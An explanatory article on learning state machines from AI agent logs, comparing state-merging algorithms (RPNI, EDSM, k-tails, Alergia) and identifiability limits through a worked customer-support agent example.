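# Learning automata from AI agent logs: what state-merging algorithms recover and where they fail

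## What does it mean to learn an automaton from an agent's log?

Automata learning constructs a state machine from observations of a system's behaviour. A state machine, or finite automaton, has a finite number of states and rules for moving between them as events occur. A turnstile, for example, is either locked or unlocked. State-merging algorithms, one family of learning methods, arrange recorded runs in a tree and join the parts that appear to have the same possible continuations, until a compact machine remains that could have produced the recordings. Automata learning has long been used outside the study of formal languages. *Interpreting Finite Automata for Sequential Data* (Hammerschmidt, Lin and colleagues, 2016) collects examples that include printer software, the cell cycle of yeast and the way drivers follow the car ahead.

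In 2025 and 2026, researchers began applying these methods to the logs of AI agents built on large language models. An operator may have thousands of runs, which may all differ and can each take hundreds of steps. An automaton with twenty states is small enough for a person to inspect. Whether it accurately describes how the agent works depends on what the log records and what we mean by "how the agent works".

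### What an agent is and what its log records

A language model by itself takes in text and puts out text. It becomes an agent when an ordinary program, called the harness, runs it in a loop and acts on what it writes. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) gives an example from a coding product's documentation, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) describes the loop that mainstream harnesses share. The harness first sets up the standing instructions and the list of tools. It then assembles the conversation so far, sends it to the model and inspects the reply. If the reply contains a tool call, the harness runs the tool and appends the result to the conversation. The harness compresses the conversation if it has grown too long, then repeats the loop. The loop stops when the model returns an answer instead of a tool call. OpenAI's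 *A practical guide to building agents* lists errors and a maximum number of turns among the other common stopping conditions. Tools are functions that the model can call by name, such as a database search or a refund. The environment is everything the model reaches through those tools, such as files, databases, websites and customers.

The log of one run is a trace. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses the term for the complete record of an attempt, including the model's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. It distinguishes the trace from the outcome. An agent may end its trace by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation.

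Few logs contain everything in that definition, and a learner has only what the operator chose to keep. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers record inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans an agent rejected. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) describes the relevant logging standards as still changing.

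The learner cannot work on raw text. Every method discussed here needs an alphabet, which is a finite set of event symbols, and an abstraction function, which is a rule that turns each log entry into one of those symbols. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) treats a trace as a list of messages, each with a role such as user, assistant or tool, and maps every message to one symbol. Its twelve datasets need between 6 and 42 symbols. The learner receives only the resulting strings of symbols.

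### A support agent with an error limit

Suppose a customer-support agent's log has an alphabet of four symbols: t for a successful tool call, e for a failed one, d (done) for finishing the case, and h for handing it to a human. The agent must hand over the case at its second error, and only then. OpenAI recommends a similar rule, in which the agent escalates to a person once it exceeds a set limit on retries.

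The true machine has four states: *no error*, *one error*, *two errors* and *ended*. The agent starts in *no error*. A failure (e) moves it from *no error* to *one error*, or from *one error* to *two errors*. In either of the first two states, a success (t) leaves the state unchanged and finishing (d) leads to *ended*. In *two errors*, the agent can only hand over (h), which also leads to *ended*, where the run stops. So t t d, t e t d and e t e h are all possible complete runs. The string e h is impossible because the agent hands over after only one error, and e e t d is impossible because the agent continues working after two.

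The error count is a hidden state, meaning that it affects what may happen next but cannot be recovered from the last event alone. The log does not record the count directly. If we see only that the latest call failed, we cannot tell whether the agent is free to try again or must hand over, but with the whole trace we can count the errors and find out. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025) uses a car alarm that has the same property. The alarm is silent while the car is closed, whether locked or unlocked, but opening the door sets it off only if the car is locked.

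### The machines in question

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) is a tuple $(Q, \Sigma, \delta, q_0, F)$, where $Q$ is the finite set of states, $\Sigma$ the alphabet, $\delta$ the transition function, $q_0$ the start state and $F$ the set of accepting states. The automaton is deterministic because $\delta$ gives at most one next state for each state and symbol. In the support agent, $\delta$(*one error*, e) = *two errors*. With *ended* as the only accepting state, the DFA accepts t e t d and rejects e h. It distinguishes possible runs from impossible ones but doesn't represent how common the possible ones are.

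A probabilistic automaton also gives each transition a probability, and the probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities along its path. Suppose that in both *no error* and *one error* the next event is a success with probability 0.6, a failure with probability 0.2 and a finish with probability 0.2, and that the handover from *two errors* is certain. Then t e d has probability 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and e e h has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.04. The automaton also gives the probability of outcomes that many traces share, such as ending up with a human. Leaving successes aside, a failure and a finish are equally likely in each of the first two states, so ½ × ½ = ¼ of all cases reach a second error and are handed to a human.

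A Markov chain, a close relative of an automaton, is a set of states with a probability for each move, where the next state depends only on the present one. In the simplest chain for a log, the state is the last event, so the chain gives the probability that a t is followed by another t, by an e, and so on. In a labelled Markov chain, several states can have the same label, so a state can also reflect earlier events. A labelled chain for the support agent needs seven states: a start, two that appear in the log as t (before any error and after one error), two that appear as e (the first and the second), a d and an h.

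State merging begins from the prefix tree, which has one state for every distinct beginning of a trace in the log. Three runs, t d, t e d and e e h, give a tree of eight states: the empty beginning, t, t d, t e, t e d, e, e e and e e h. In von Berg and Aichernig's account of the method, the tree describes only the observed traces. It therefore has no path for a new trace such as t t d, although the agent can surely make two successful calls before it finishes.

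The algorithm learns by merging states of the tree. If it finds the state after t equivalent to the start state, it merges the two, and the branch labelled t becomes a loop. The machine then allows any number of successful calls. Hammerschmidt and colleagues describe this as the way such algorithms generalise, since a machine with a loop accepts infinitely many strings, while a tree accepts only finitely many. Merging can also introduce errors. If a learner merges the state after e with the state after e e, it loses the error count, and its machine allows the agent to fail indefinitely. The result therefore depends mostly on the learner's rules for merging states.

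All this assumes that the agent behaves like a finite automaton. The support agent needs to count only to two, but agents in general can keep notes and files. In *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?*, Koohestani, Li and colleagues (2025) sort agent architectures by the memory they can carry from one step to the next. If the architecture bounds that memory, the set of possible traces is regular, meaning that some finite automaton describes it exactly. If the agent has an unbounded stack, for instance for subtasks that call further subtasks, a finite automaton no longer suffices in general. With unlimited storage that it can read and write at will, the agent can in principle behave like any computer program. Whether a common agent loop has bounded memory depends on whether the developer caps the history that the model can reread. Without a cap, a learned automaton is an approximation, though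 runs are often short enough that the difference may not matter.

### Learning from a log and learning by asking

Passive learning uses existing data, such as system logs, while in active learning the learner queries the system as it learns. The classic active method is L\*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. It uses two kinds of query, which *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?* (Menaged, Lior and colleagues, 2026) describes. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a particular string belongs to the target language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct. If it isn't, the learner receives a counterexample, which is a string that the proposed automaton classifies incorrectly. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) also studies other kinds of query, but membership and equivalence queries suffice for finite automata.

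A set of Oxford lecture notes, *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, works through an example similar to the error count. The target is the set of strings of a's and b's in which the number of b's leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. The learner first proposes a one-state machine that accepts nothing, and receives the counterexample b b b. Because it can ask membership queries, it can find where its machine goes wrong on that string, and it then adds a state and proposes again. The second machine has two states and fails on the same counterexample, but the next has four states and tracks the count correctly.

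For a target with $m$ states and counterexamples of at most $n$ symbols, L\* needs no more than $m$ equivalence queries and about $m^2(1+|\Sigma|) + m\log_2 n$ membership queries. The support agent has five states, including a dead state for forbidden strings, so with counterexamples of up to eight events the bound is five equivalence queries and 140 membership queries.

This is easy in theory but hard with a real agent. To answer the membership query for e e t d, a tester must make the agent's tools fail twice in a row and watch what it does. Model outputs vary between runs, so an agent that doesn't continue the sequence in one trial might do so in another, and the tester has to repeat the trial. An equivalence query is harder still, because it has to be answered by someone who already knows the true machine. Cho and colleagues rule out L\* for agent traces because it needs an oracle that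 trace analysis does not have.

An auditor is usually in a weaker position than a tester, who can query the agent, because the auditor has only the log of past runs. The agent may be live, with tool calls that affect real customers, and it may belong to another company. It may also have changed since the runs. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) observes that harness code changes much faster than developers retrain models, and that an update can alter which tools exist, what the model sees and when the loop ends, without any change to the model. An auditor who queries the current agent may therefore be examining a different system from the one that produced the log.

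A log is positive-only data, meaning it contains examples of what happened but none of what cannot happen. A run in which the agent failed its task is still a positive example, because the agent did produce it. Cho and colleagues therefore give their learner both successful and failed runs, which yields a model of what the agent does. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, use only 2 to 10 passing runs, because they want a standard of correct behaviour to check new runs against. Their model describes what the agent does when things go well. Both methods are passive learning from positive examples only.

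### Three things "control structure" may mean

People who learn automata from agents hope to recover control structure, which is whatever determines which event may or will follow, including any memory of earlier events. In an ordinary program the control structure is the code, but in an agent there are at least three candidates.

An agent's behavior depends on both the harness's program and the model's probabilities of calling each tool in a given conversation. The program is deterministic and finite, and in principle anyone with access can read it. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) separates the two formally. In state $s$, the harness sends the model a prompt $p(s)$. The model $M$ returns a reply $c$, drawn at random from a distribution $M(p(s))$. A fixed harness function then computes the next state from $s$ and $c$, so all the randomness in this scheme comes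 from $M$.

The third candidate is the joint behaviour of agent and environment. Koohestani and colleagues model an agent as a finite control program plus a random policy that selects among the actions the program permits. In their model, the agent and environment form a closed loop that generates traces, and each step of a trace pairs something the agent perceives with something it does. The loop defines a probability distribution over traces. A log is a sample from that distribution, so it is direct evidence of the joint behaviour but only indirect evidence of the program and the model's habits.

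Suppose that every trace in a large log from the support agent obeys the rule about the second error. The harness may contain a counter that forces the handover. The model may instead hand over because its instructions tell it to, and it has complied so far. Or the company's order system may lock a case after two failed calls, leaving a handover as the only option. All three arrangements can produce the same traces with the same frequencies, and a perfect learner would return the same four-state machine for each. An auditor would still distinguish them, because the counter would force the handover even if the company replaced the model, a new model might not follow the instructions, and the lock is not part of the agent.

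The same caution applies to probabilities. Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, learned a labelled Markov chain from 20 runs of a hacking agent against a Linux machine with a deliberate security flaw. Once the agent had found the flaw, it took full control at the next step in 30% of cases and kept exploring in the rest. That figure describes the combination of one model, one harness and one target. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe their chains as capturing both the agent's behaviour and the environment's response, but they also make the stronger claim that the method infers latent states "in the agent's decision-making". The target machine has memory too, so a state that the learner separates out may belong to the target instead of the agent.

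Cho and colleagues built a single automaton from the traces of four language models on a customer-service benchmark, and it could replay all four models' traces in full. They take this as evidence that the harness shapes the order of events more than the model does. The comparison gives evidence about the model's effect, since the models varied, but it cannot separate the effect of the harness's program from that of the environment, because the harness, tools and tasks all stayed the same.

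## How do state-merging learners decide which states to merge?

State-merging learners follow much the same procedure and differ mainly in the test that allows or forbids a merge. *FlexFringe* (Verwer and Hammerschmidt, 2022) describes a program designed around this fact. To learn a different kind of automaton, a user writes one new file containing the test and leaves the rest of the program unchanged. The choice of test can determine whether the learner recovers the support agent's error count from a log or erases it.

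### Red states, blue states and folding

The learner starts from the prefix tree and colours its states. Red states are settled and will appear in the final machine. Blue states are the direct successors of red ones, and they are the current candidates for merging. The rest of the tree has no colour yet. At the outset only the start state is red. The learner then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a blue state and tests whether it can merge with one of the red states.
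2. If the test allows a merge, the red state takes over the blue state's incoming and outgoing transitions.
3. If the red state now has two transitions with the same symbol, the learner merges their targets too, and carries on down both subtrees until every state has at most one transition per symbol. This step is called folding, or determinisation.
4. If the blue state fits no red state, the learner promotes it to red. The machine has gained a state.
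5. The learner colours the uncoloured successors of red states blue, and stops when no blue state remains.

Because of folding, a single merge can force others. Take a log of four support runs, t d, t e d, e t d and e e h, whose prefix tree has ten states. If the learner merges the state after t into the start, the start gains a loop labelled t. It also has two transitions labelled e, its own to the state after e and an inherited one to the state after t e. A deterministic machine may have only one of them, so the learner merges the two targets as well. Merging states on the basis of successful calls has therefore also committed the learner to a model in which a first failure has the same consequences whether or not a success came before it. If folding joins any two states that the test forbids joining, the original merge fails too, as Hammerschmidt and colleagues specify in their pseudocode.

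Trying a merge takes little computation. In FlexFringe, each merged state keeps its own data and receives a pointer to the state that now represents it, so the program can undo a trial merge by resetting pointers and subtracting counts. Considering only red-blue pairs also avoids many comparisons. Verwer and Hammerschmidt point out that, in principle, some sequence of red-blue merges and promotions still leads to any machine that merging could produce from the tree.

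In practice the learner follows only one such sequence. It is greedy and does not undo merges. *Improving Software Model Inference by Combining State Merging and Markov Models* (Alsaeedi, 2016) lists this as a weakness of evidence-driven merging, one of the methods below, but the problem is general. Once two states are merged, every later comparison uses their pooled data. Exhaustive search is rarely an option because finding the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled strings is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently in every case.

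### RPNI: merge unless a rejected string gets in

RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), which Oncina and García published in 1992, needs both accepted and rejected strings. It goes through the candidate merges in a fixed order and makes the first one it can. It refuses a merge only if the merge, including its folding, would join the state where an accepted string ends to the state where a rejected string ends, because the machine would then accept a string it should reject.

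*Learning Several Languages from Labeled Strings* (Linard, 2018) takes the blue states in alphabetical order. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath, 2025) notes that the published algorithm leaves some choices about order open, and that these choices can change how well the result captures the language. For the support agent, the learner takes states with shorter strings first, and orders those with strings of equal length alphabetically.

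The accepted strings are the four runs above. Suppose somebody who knows the agent also supplies six rejected strings. In three of them (t, e and e e), the agent stops without finishing the case or handing it over. The other three break the error rule, because the agent hands over after one error in e h and carries on after two in e e t d and e t e d.

The first candidate is the state after e, and the only red state is the start. Merging them gives the start a loop labelled e, and folding then merges the state after e e into the start as well. That state continues with a handover (h), so the start now permits h at any time. The merged machine accepts e h, which is on the rejected list, so RPNI rejects the merge and promotes the state after e. The second candidate is the state after t. Merging it into the start has the effects described earlier, and RPNI keeps the merge because the resulting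 machine accepts none of the six rejected strings. The rest of the run follows, with each state named by the shortest string that leads to it.

| Blue state | Red states tried, in order | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| e | start | No: would accept e h. Promote e. |
| t | start | Merge with start. |
| d | start, e | No: would accept t, or e. Promote d. |
| e d | start, e, d | First two fail as for d. Merge with d. |
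| e e | start, e, d | No: would accept e e t d, e h, or e e. Promote e e. |
| e t | start, e | Start fails: would accept e t e d. Merge with e. |
| e e h | start, e, d | First two fail as for d. Merge with d. |

Four red states remain. The start is *no error*, e is *one error*, e e is *two errors* and d is *ended*. Their transitions are exactly those of the true machine, so four runs were enough to recover it, given the right rejected strings.

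The sixth row shows how the result depends on those strings. Without e t e d on the list, RPNI could merge the state after e t with the start. The learned agent would then return to its start state when a call succeeded after a first error, and the rule would become "hand over after two errors in a row". All four recorded runs also fit that rule, so an auditor reading the diagram would find a plausible policy that the agent does not follow.

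In an audit, the difficulty is obtaining such strings. An auditor can write t, e and e e knowing only that every run ends in d or h. The other three are instances of the rule the auditor hopes to discover, so anyone who can write them already knows a good part of it.

### Evidence-driven merging: score the candidates first

RPNI takes the first permitted merge, even if a later one has far more support. Lang, Pearlmutter and Price published evidence-driven state merging (EDSM) in 1998. It compares the permitted merges and takes the one with the most support. EDSM won Abbadingo One, a competition in learning automata from labelled strings.

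The score usually counts agreeing labels. A merge gains a point each time it or its folding combines two states where accepted strings end, or two where rejected strings end. A clash between an accepted and a rejected string still rules the merge out, and states where no labelled string ends add nothing to the score. The reasoning is that a wrong merge would eventually produce a clash, so each agreement is some evidence that the merge is correct.

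Suppose the support agent's list of rejected strings lacks both e h and e t e d, but the log contains a fifth run, e t e h. If the learner follows RPNI's order, it still arrives at the same four red states, and then has to place the state after e t. RPNI joins it to the start, since that is the first permitted merge. Scoring gives a different answer at this point:

- Merging with the start pairs the end of e t d with the end of t d. The score is 1.
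- Merging with *one error* pairs the end of e t d with the end of t e d, and also the end of e t e h with the end of e e h. The score is 2.

EDSM correctly chooses the second merge, but by a margin of only one point. With five runs, it could easily have made a wrong merge at an earlier step. EDSM's advantage over RPNI appears with larger sets of labelled strings, where correct merges produce many agreements.

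Alsaeedi uses another common version of the score, which counts the states that a merge would remove from the tree. This version does not require labeled strings.

### What happens with no rejected strings

An agent's log is positive-only data, meaning it contains no rejected strings. RPNI refuses a merge only when the resulting automaton would accept a rejected string, so if we give it the four runs alone, it never refuses one. It merges the start state with the state after e, then with the state after t, and then with the states that end the runs. The result is a single accepting state with a loop for each of t, e, d and h. This automaton accepts every string over the alphabet, including h h d, in which the agent hands over the case twice and then finishes it.

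RPNI implementations take the first merge that is valid with respect to the rejecting examples, as described in the documentation of a Go implementation on pkg.go.dev. If there are no rejecting examples, every merge is valid.

Cho and colleagues explain that EDSM also merges all states into one when it has no negative examples, because every candidate merge scores zero. Scoring merges by the number of states removed instead of the number of labels that agree changes the order of the merges but still forbids none of them. Alsaeedi tested that version on randomly generated machines, using only accepted traces. With a minimum merge score of zero or one, the learned machines had a balanced accuracy of 0.5 on test strings, no better than guessing. Raising the minimum blocks some bad merges but also good ones, and Alsaeedi found no reliable way to choose it for a given log.

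The collapsed machine can replay every trace in the log without a fault, so a check of replay alone would not expose it.

Neither of the two obvious repairs is satisfactory. The first is to label every unfinished beginning of a run as rejected. In the tree itself, a state where no run ended is unlabelled, neither accepting nor rejecting. Rejecting these beginnings would be correct for the support agent, because every complete run ends in d or h. But the only distinction RPNI would keep is between runs still in progress and runs that have ended. It would return a two-state machine that does not count errors and lets the agent succeed, fail, finish or hand over at any moment until it stops.

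The other repair, which Alsaeedi credits to Heule and Verwer, is to refuse any merge that adds a new transition to a red state, on the assumption that red states are already complete. In the four-run log, this blocks the bad merge of the state after e with the start, because it would give the start a transition for h. It also blocks the good merge of the state after t with the start, because it would give the start a transition for d, and no recorded run begins with d. The assumption becomes more reliable as the log grows and includes more of the transitions that red states permit, but a transition missing from the log may still be possible.

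### k-tails: equal futures up to a fixed length

The k-tails algorithm, which Biermann and Feldman published in 1972, uses only a log of accepted runs. It merges two states if they have the same set of tails, which are the sequences of $k$ events that can follow a state. Folding then proceeds as before.

In an ideal log, where every possible continuation has appeared, the tails of *no error* with $k=1$ are t, e and d. *One error* has the same tails, so the algorithm merges the two states. Folding then merges *two errors* with them, and the result is the two-state machine without an error count. With $k=2$, the algorithm keeps *no error* and *one error* separate because their tails differ. An error from *one error* leads to a forced handover, so its tails include e h. The tails of *no error* include e t, e e and e d, but not e h.

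The tails must be longer when the agent has to remember more. If the agent had to hand over at its fifth error, the shortest tail that distinguishes *no error* from *one error* would be four errors and a handover, so the learner would need $k=5$. Someone who doesn't know the error limit cannot know which $k$ to use. Alsaeedi reports that developers essentially choose $k$ by judgement, and that too small a value merges states that differ, while too large a value leaves equivalent states separate.

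Merging is harder with real logs, because two equivalent states have equal sets of tails only if the log contains all the tails of both. In the tree of four runs, with $k=1$, the start and the state after e both have the tails e and t, so the algorithm wrongly merges them. The state after t has the tails d and e, so the algorithm wrongly keeps it separate from the start. A larger $k$ needs even more data, since the number of possible tails multiplies with each added event. On traces from the coding agent SWE-agent, Cho and colleagues obtained 75 states with $k=1$ and 333 with $k=2$.

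Some variants of k-tails can merge states whose tails are not identical. Alsaeedi tested one that merges two states if they share at least one tail, and it did better than the original for $k$ above 1 when traces were scarce. The sk-strings method compares only the most probable tails, up to a chosen share of the total probability, so one rare continuation does not prevent a merge. K-tails, by contrast, treats a tail the same whether it followed a state once or ten thousand times.

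### Alergia: a statistical test of frequencies

Alergia, which Carrasco and Oncina published in 1994, learns a probabilistic automaton and also needs no rejected strings. It merges two states unless their continuations differ by more than chance would explain. Suppose the log contains $n_1$ visits to one state, of which $f_1$ continued with a certain symbol, and $n_2$ visits to another, of which $f_2$ did. The two states are compatible on that symbol if

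$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

The right-hand side comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A frequency observed over $n$ independent visits differs from the true probability by more than $\sqrt{\frac12\ln\frac2\alpha}/\sqrt n$ with probability at most $\alpha$. This bound is the frequency's margin of error, and two frequencies pass the test if they differ by less than the sum of their margins. The learner applies the test to the frequency of every symbol, and usually also to the frequency with which runs end in each state. It then does the same for the pairs of successors that folding would join, for their successors, and so on down the tree, and rejects the merge if any test fails.

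The user chooses $\alpha$. A smaller value widens the margin, so the learner merges more readily and returns fewer states. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the square root is 1.358, so if both states have $n$ visits, the test detects only differences of at least $2.716/\sqrt n$. Alergia therefore needs only 8 visits to each state to detect that a symbol always follows one and never follows the other, but about 2,950 visits to each to detect that a symbol follows one 5% of the time and the other 10% of the time.

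The learner needs the recursive part of the test to separate the support agent's *no error* and *one error* states. Both states give the same probabilities for the next event, so no amount of data will distinguish them by that event alone. They differ only after the next error, when the agent carries on if it was in *no error* but must hand over if it was in *one error*.

In 100 runs with exactly the expected proportions, 20 begin with an error, and four of those continue with a second error. When the learner considers merging the state after e with the start, their next-event frequencies are identical. It then compares their successors on e. One is the state after e, with 20 visits and no handovers, and the other is the state after e e, with 4 visits and 4 handovers. The handover frequencies differ by 1, which slightly exceeds the threshold of $1.358\,(1/\sqrt{20}+1/\sqrt{4}) = 0.98$, so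 the learner rejects the merge and the automaton still counts errors. With 50 runs, the same two states have 10 and 2 visits, which gives a threshold of 1.39. Two frequencies cannot differ by more than 1, so the learner accepts the merge and the error count is lost.

Even with the same test, the order in which a learner tries merges can determine whether it finds the agent's memory in the smaller log. Carrasco and Oncina's algorithm takes the states nearest the root first, and misses the memory. Verwer and Hammerschmidt usually take the most frequent blue state first, so that merges rest on as much evidence as possible. In the log of 50 runs, that is the state after t, with 30 visits. Merging it into the start is correct, and folding then pools the first error of every run, whether it came at once or after several successes. This raises the visits to the state after the first error from 10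 to 25, and to the state after an immediate second error from 2 to 5. The larger counts lower the threshold to 0.88, so the learner keeps *one error* separate and finds the memory.

The learner needs more runs when the events that distinguish the states are rarer. Suppose the agent's tools fail with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, and the probability of success rises by the same amount. The rule is as strict as before but seldom applies in the logged runs, so the learner needs about 6,000 runs to separate the two states if it considers the state after e first, and about 1,300 if it merges the successes first.

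### Rare states and repeated tests

These calculations suggest that Alergia is biased toward merging when data are scarce. Verwer and Hammerschmidt observe that it nearly always merges infrequent states, because there is never enough evidence that they differ, and that such merges are somewhat arbitrary. At $\alpha = 0.05$, a state with a single visit has a margin of error of 1.36, so it is compatible with any other state. Most states of a prefix tree lie far from the root and have very few visits.

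Verwer and Hammerschmidt illustrate this effect with a small example in which they give FlexFringe 20 traces over the symbols a and b, all starting with a and ending with b. After the first a, ten traces continue with another a and ten with b, so the frequency of a differs by 0.5 between the start state and the state that follows it. At FlexFringe's default of $\alpha = 0.01$, the threshold for two states with 20 visits each is 0.73, so the learner merges them and eventually returns a single state for the whole log. Setting $\alpha$ to 0.95 lowers the threshold to 0.27, and the learner finds the correct three-state machine. This setting gives up nearly all the statistical protection $\alpha$ is meant to provide, but it works here because the traces are so simple.

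Large logs cause the opposite problem, where Alergia refuses correct merges. Folding can join hundreds of pairs of states, and Alergia tests each pair separately and refuses the merge if any test fails. Even when the merge is correct, a few tests will probably fail by chance, leaving duplicate copies of the same state. The test's margins also shrink as visits accumulate, so smaller real differences are enough to block a merge. Cho and colleagues found that Alergia returned between 8 and 12 states on their datasets of up to 500 traces but 35 on the larger SWE-agent log. They attribute the growth to the test, which on large logs separates states that have the same structure and differ only in their probabilities.

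When a language model drives the agent, it reads the whole conversation, so two different histories may never give exactly the same probabilities for the next event. With a test that detects every real difference, the learner would then keep adding states as long as the log kept growing, and the formula doesn't specify which differences justify a separate state.

Later methods evaluate the merge as a whole. FlexFringe includes three, which all compare how much worse the merged machine predicts the log with how much simpler it is. They measure prediction by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that the machine assigns to the traces. The likelihood-ratio method applies one statistical test to the loss in log-likelihood, given the number of transitions the merge removes. MDI limits how far each merge may move the machine from the distribution in the original log, per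 transition removed. The third method, which uses Akaike's information criterion (AIC), merges the states if the number of transitions removed exceeds the loss in log-likelihood.

The support agent shows how the AIC rule works. Suppose the learner already has the correct four states, and the log has 100 runs in the expected proportions, with 250 visits to *no error*, 125 to *one error* and 25 to *two errors*. Merging the first two also merges the third, leaving a single working state. This reduces the number of outgoing transitions from seven to four, but lowers the log-likelihood by 94, from about −356 to about −450. The learner rejects the merge because 94 is far more than the three transitions saved. On the same 100 runs, Alergia had a margin of only 0.02 when it compared two states near the root of the tree. Much of this difference comes from timing, since the AIC comparison uses all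 400 visits, while Alergia had to decide on 24. A method that scores the whole machine still depends on having made good merges earlier.

### Current software

FlexFringe implements Alergia, the likelihood-ratio test, MDI and AIC, as well as EDSM for labelled data, and includes settings that reproduce the original algorithms. One option limits the comparison to a fixed depth, which gives k-tails. Another forbids merging states whose incoming transitions have different symbols. If the test then allows every remaining merge, the result is a plain Markov chain with one state per symbol. The Python library AALpy, which von Berg and Aichernig extended with passive learning in 2025, has a similar general red-blue learner, in which the user supplies the compatibility test and the score, and the library does the colouring and folding.

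Some options affect what appears in the printed diagram. FlexFringe can treat every state with fewer visits than a chosen threshold as a sink. It then never considers these states as candidates for merging, though folding may still absorb them, and by default it omits the remaining sinks and everything after them from the printed machine. Excluding rare states as candidates protects the statistical tests from arbitrary merges, but omitting them can hide behaviour. In the prefix tree of 100 support runs, the state reached after two immediate errors has only four visits. With a threshold of five, the printed machine would show no handover there unless earlier merges had added enough visits to that state.

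## What can and cannot be identified from logs, in theory?

A state-merging learner makes some mistakes because it has seen too few runs, and others that would remain however long the log became. E. Mark Gold made this distinction precise in 1967 with a model called identification in the limit. The learner receives examples one at a time and proposes a hypothesis after each. The examples may come in any order and may repeat, but every string of the target language must eventually appear. The learner identifies the language if, after finitely many wrong hypotheses, it settles permanently on a correct one, though it need not know when it has done so. Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, call Gold's model a common root of many later lines of research on inductive inference.

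### Why positive examples are not enough

Suppose we want to know whether a support agent's harness limits the number of successful tool calls. Ignoring failures, the possible runs are d, t d, t t d and so on. Let $L_k$ be the set of these runs with at most $k$ calls, and $L_\infty$ the set of all such runs. Each of these languages is regular.

If a learner can identify every $L_k$, an adversary who chooses the order of the examples can make it fail on $L_\infty$. The adversary shows the run d repeatedly until the learner names $L_0$, which it must eventually do because an endless series of d's is a legitimate presentation of $L_0$. The adversary then shows t d until the learner names $L_1$, then t t d until it names $L_2$, and so on. The whole sequence contains every run in $L_\infty$, so it is a legitimate presentation of $L_\infty$, yet the learner changes its hypothesis infinitely often.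 Therefore, no learner can identify all regular languages from positive examples alone.

Rejected strings remove the difficulty. If the limit is $k$, a rejected run with $k+1$ calls eventually appears and rules out every higher limit. With both accepted and rejected strings, a learner can go through all finite automata in order of size and always output the first one that fits the examples so far. It will eventually settle on a correct one, though this may take impractically long.

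Dana Angluin showed in 1980 which classes of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language $L$ in the class needs a tell-tale, a finite set of strings from $L$ that is not contained in any proper subset of $L$ in the class. There must also be a procedure that lists the tell-tale of any given language. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can choose $L$ without risking too large a language. In the example, the run with exactly $k$ calls is a tell-tale for $L_k$. But $L_\infty$ has none, because any finite set of runs has a longest one, and if that run has $k$ calls, $L_k$ contains the whole set.

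A learner can therefore succeed if it assumes enough about the target in advance. If the machine has at most $n$ states over a known alphabet, there are only finitely many candidate languages, and each has a tell-tale. The learner can always choose a smallest candidate language that contains the log. *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting* (Bordais and Neider, 2025) studies this approach and notes that, without such restrictions, two useless machines fit any log, one that accepts exactly the recorded runs and one that accepts everything. Bounding the number of states excludes the first if $n$ is small enough, and requiring a smallest language excludes the second whenever a candidate with a smaller language also fits. Someone still has to choose $n$. If it is too small, the true machine is not among the candidates. If it is very large, the learner will favour a machine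 that accepts little beyond the recorded runs.

Cho and colleagues make the stronger assumption that the last event determines the state. They build a directly-follows automaton, which has one state per symbol plus a start state, and they cite Gold's result to explain why they do not claim to recover the machine that generated the traces. A directly-follows automaton can be identified once the log contains every transition. By their bound for the coding agent SWE-agent, 693 independent traces are enough for a 95% chance of seeing all 51 transitions, if each appears in at least 1% of traces. For the support agent, this procedure would converge on the wrong automaton however long the log, because the error count cannot be inferred from the last event.

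Learning to generate valid strings of a language from positive examples is easier than identifying the language. Kleinberg and Mullainathan showed in 2024 that, under broad conditions, a learner can come to generate new valid strings of a language it cannot identify, as Papazov and Flammarion (2025) recount in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*. A model that produces only realistic traces may therefore still describe their source incorrectly.

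### Characteristic samples

Identification in the limit does not specify how many examples a learner needs, so theorists use characteristic samples to study this. *Passive Learning of Symbolic Automata over Monotonic Algebras* (2026) follows Colin de la Higuera's general definition. A characteristic sample for a given language and algorithm is a set of accepted and rejected strings from which the algorithm returns a correct automaton, even when more correctly labelled strings are added.

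The requirement about additions matters because a sample that gives an exact result can stop doing so when another correct run is added. RPNI recovered the support agent exactly from four accepted runs (t d, t e d, e t d and e e h) and six rejected strings. Suppose the log also contains the correct run d, in which the agent finishes the case at once. RPNI then considers the state after d first and tries merging it with the start state. This makes the start state accepting, so the machine accepts the empty string. RPNI keeps the merge because the empty string is not among the rejected strings. It then also merges the state after t with the state after e, and the learned agent treats an initial success like a failure.

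A proper characteristic sample for RPNI starts from the shortest string that leads to each state. For the support agent these are the empty string, e, e e and d. The sample needs an accepted run through each of these states and through each transition that leaves them. It also needs evidence that keeps different states apart. Whenever one of the shortest strings and a one-symbol extension of another lead to different states, some continuation must appear as accepted after one and rejected after the other. Thirteen strings meet these requirements:

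- Accepted: d, e d, t d, t e d, e t d and e e h.
- Rejected: the empty string, e, t, e e, e t, e e d and e t e d.

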